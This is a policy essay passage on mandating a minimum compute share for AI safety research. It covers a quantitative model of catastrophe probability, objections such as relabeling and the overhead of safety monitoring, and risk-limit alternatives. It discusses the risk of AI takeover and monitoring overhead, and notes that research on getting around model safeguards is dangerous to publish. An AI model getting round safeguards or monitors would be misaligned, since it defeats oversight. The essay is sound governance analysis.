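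A cap should cover experiments with new methods as well as large training runs. Lifland warns that if a rule only delays training, researchers will accumulate unused improvements, and progress will jump when training resumes. Others could steal the improvements in the meantime.

Compute can build up too. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes a different AI Futures Project plan, in which the United States and China would pause progress in AI software while building huge numbers of chips. If the deal broke down, those chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster. A cap in one country has a milder version of this problem, because companies could quickly move the chips that serve customers back to capabilities research.

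### Who should give up the compute?

More compute for safety means less for customers or for capabilities research. Gan compares these two trade-offs in a model of the period between the first AI that can fully automate coding and the first that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and 50% of compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

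A regulator in the model wants to minimize the probability that people permanently lose control of AI, subject to two limits. Customers can't lose more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over those 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger by e^(−S). If s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, the monthly increase in S is

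0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5)).

At the original 5% share, this halves the danger about every eight months. Doubling the share to 10% makes knowledge grow only about 21% faster, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period.

The value of customer services is proportional to the square root of customers' compute. If the cut is constant, an 11.5% loss of value therefore corresponds to reducing customers' share of compute from 45% to about 35% (0.885² × 45%). Safety research gets the difference, which raises its share to almost 15%. The regulator can also give safety research more compute at the beginning and less later, for the same total loss to customers.

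| How safety gets its compute | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no change | 5% | 75% |
| Constant cut to customers | 14.8% | 58% |
| Cut in two stages | 25.8% for the first 30% of capability progress, then 5% | 52% |
| Cut in twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51% |

Safety research does more good early because its findings reduce all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less from an early cut, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then.

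If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14%. The plan reduces H by the same proportion in both cases, a little under half.

Letting the regulator cut capabilities research as well lowers the 51% by less than one more point. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays better models and keeps customers waiting longer for the chips that research no longer needs. If all those chips could serve customers afterward, customers would have 95% of compute, and it would be better to take the compute for safety from them. If customers' share stayed at 45%, it would be better to take some of it from research. The two options are equally good when customers' share is 63.5%.

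The answer can also depend on the lab. In the model, once capabilities research uses more than about 64% of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, whatever customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that a lab like this should slow its capabilities research, although the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work. Cutting research matters more when customers are allowed to lose much more. If they can lose up to 69% of the value of their services, the best plan lowers the probability to 30% when only customers give up compute, and to 21% or less when research does too.

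### How far to trust the model

The fall from 75% to 51% is a calculation from assumptions, not an estimate of what a real law would achieve. Both the 75% and the judgment that careful regulation could lower it to 40% come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats the drop to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set the assumed productivity of safety research. If a year of safety research would help less than this, the benefit from extra compute would also be smaller.

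The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because a system still under human control can help align its successors. In one test where the danger continued past that point, a constant plan with the 11.5% limit left the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The model includes only one lab and represents its rivals with a deadline.

Gan's plan starts with a high safety share and lowers it, whereas ptd and the AI Futures Project would start low and raise it. The AI Futures Project would start low because regulators need time to learn how to enforce a minimum. It also expects time to be more valuable later, when more capable AIs can help with safety research. Gan's main results assume that researchers learn equally fast from a given share of compute throughout the period. In the model, compute for safety would grow relative to compute for customers only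 if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. That seems possible if AI does most of the research, but nobody has measured it.

Gan also tested a regulator that has to choose a constant plan without knowing how safety research works. Not knowing how productive the research was added at most 0.3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, compared with the best informed plan. Not knowing whether it also advanced capabilities added up to 5.9 points with the 11.5% limit, if customers could later use all the spare chips. So even in a model that ignores relabeling, knowing which safety projects also improve capabilities helps a lot.

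### Should governments require a minimum share?

A minimum share is simple enough for the public to understand, and an auditor can check it without judging the quality of the research. It is also hard to cut without people noticing. If OpenAI had been required to publish its safety compute every two weeks, people might have learned within months that its Superalignment team was short of chips. They learned it when Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote about it after resigning.

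Companies are also under strong pressure to spend on other things. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and notes that AI developers have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending. A company that raises its safety share alone may fall behind. If a law makes its main competitors do the same, it loses less ground, except to foreign companies the law doesn't cover.

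The most obvious objection to a compute minimum is that it rewards using compute instead of getting results. A team that found a way to run its tests with less compute would have to use the rest on something else, and a company with few good ideas might run large, pointless experiments. The AI Futures Project would let companies donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would help. University researchers who can't afford to study large models could probably use it well. A minimum still wouldn't help much if the field is short of good researchers rather than compute, or if the most useful work is theoretical.

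Companies could also relabel capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes checking whether a company has published the work, instead of judging whether it is about safety. By default, the company would have to publish the results and code of everything it ran on its safety compute. If it used that compute for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

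This is a clever solution, but it could make the research less useful. Safety researchers may need to test a company's newest models and training methods, which the company won't want to reveal. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that exposes a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for more exceptions. Companies could use each exception to hide capabilities research. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish, such as a new way to get around a model's safeguards.

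A third objection is that a minimum for research penalizes companies that build safety into their operations. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring didn't count toward the minimum, a company might weaken it to free up chips for research that did. If monitoring did count, Dean and Larsen's mock-up company, which uses 4% of its compute for research with little benefit to capabilities and 4% for safeguards, could meet an 8% minimum without doing any more research. Separate minimums would solve this, but a regulator would then have to decide how much monitoring each company needs.

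A company can also meet a minimum while its capabilities research grows. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and gives 25 to safety, 50 to capabilities and 25 to customers. A year later it has 400 units and divides them the same way. It has met the minimum throughout, but its capabilities compute has risen from 50 units to 200. Supporters can reply that safety compute has also quadrupled, but this is a good answer only if safety research keeps up with capabilities research when both grow equally fast. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for customers is a better answer, because it leaves little for capabilities whatever the safety share.

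### Requiring results instead

Governments could instead require companies to keep the risk from their AI systems below a certain level. Companies would then have a reason to choose whatever reduced risk most, including safer but less efficient designs, better monitoring or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Anthropic's policy proposal partly takes this approach. It would make large developers test their models and have independent evaluators review the results, and would let the government block or deter the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Its main recommendations don't include a minimum for safety research.

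The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be the best system if governments could run it well. Its example is a maximum existential risk of about 1% per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk. For three companies over 18 months, the total would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, close to the group's example target of 40%. But if the limit slowed companies down so that the dangerous period lasted 30 months, the total would be about 60%. A monthly limit would therefore have to be stricter for a longer period.

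Estimating the risk of an AI takeover to within a percentage point is far harder than measuring compute. There are no past takeovers to check the estimates against, and companies would press assessors for low numbers. Mills reports that some people already distrust independent evaluators because of their close ties to the industry. A government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute rule that applied equally to every company.

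A limit on near-term risk might also do little to encourage research that takes years to become useful. A company could stay below this month's limit by monitoring its current models closely, without studying how to control much stronger ones. A minimum research share addresses that gap, so a government could reasonably use both. A 5% safety minimum, with published results, seems worth trying first. It would cost companies fairly little and let regulators find out whether the publication rule works before they rely on it for a 25% minimum.
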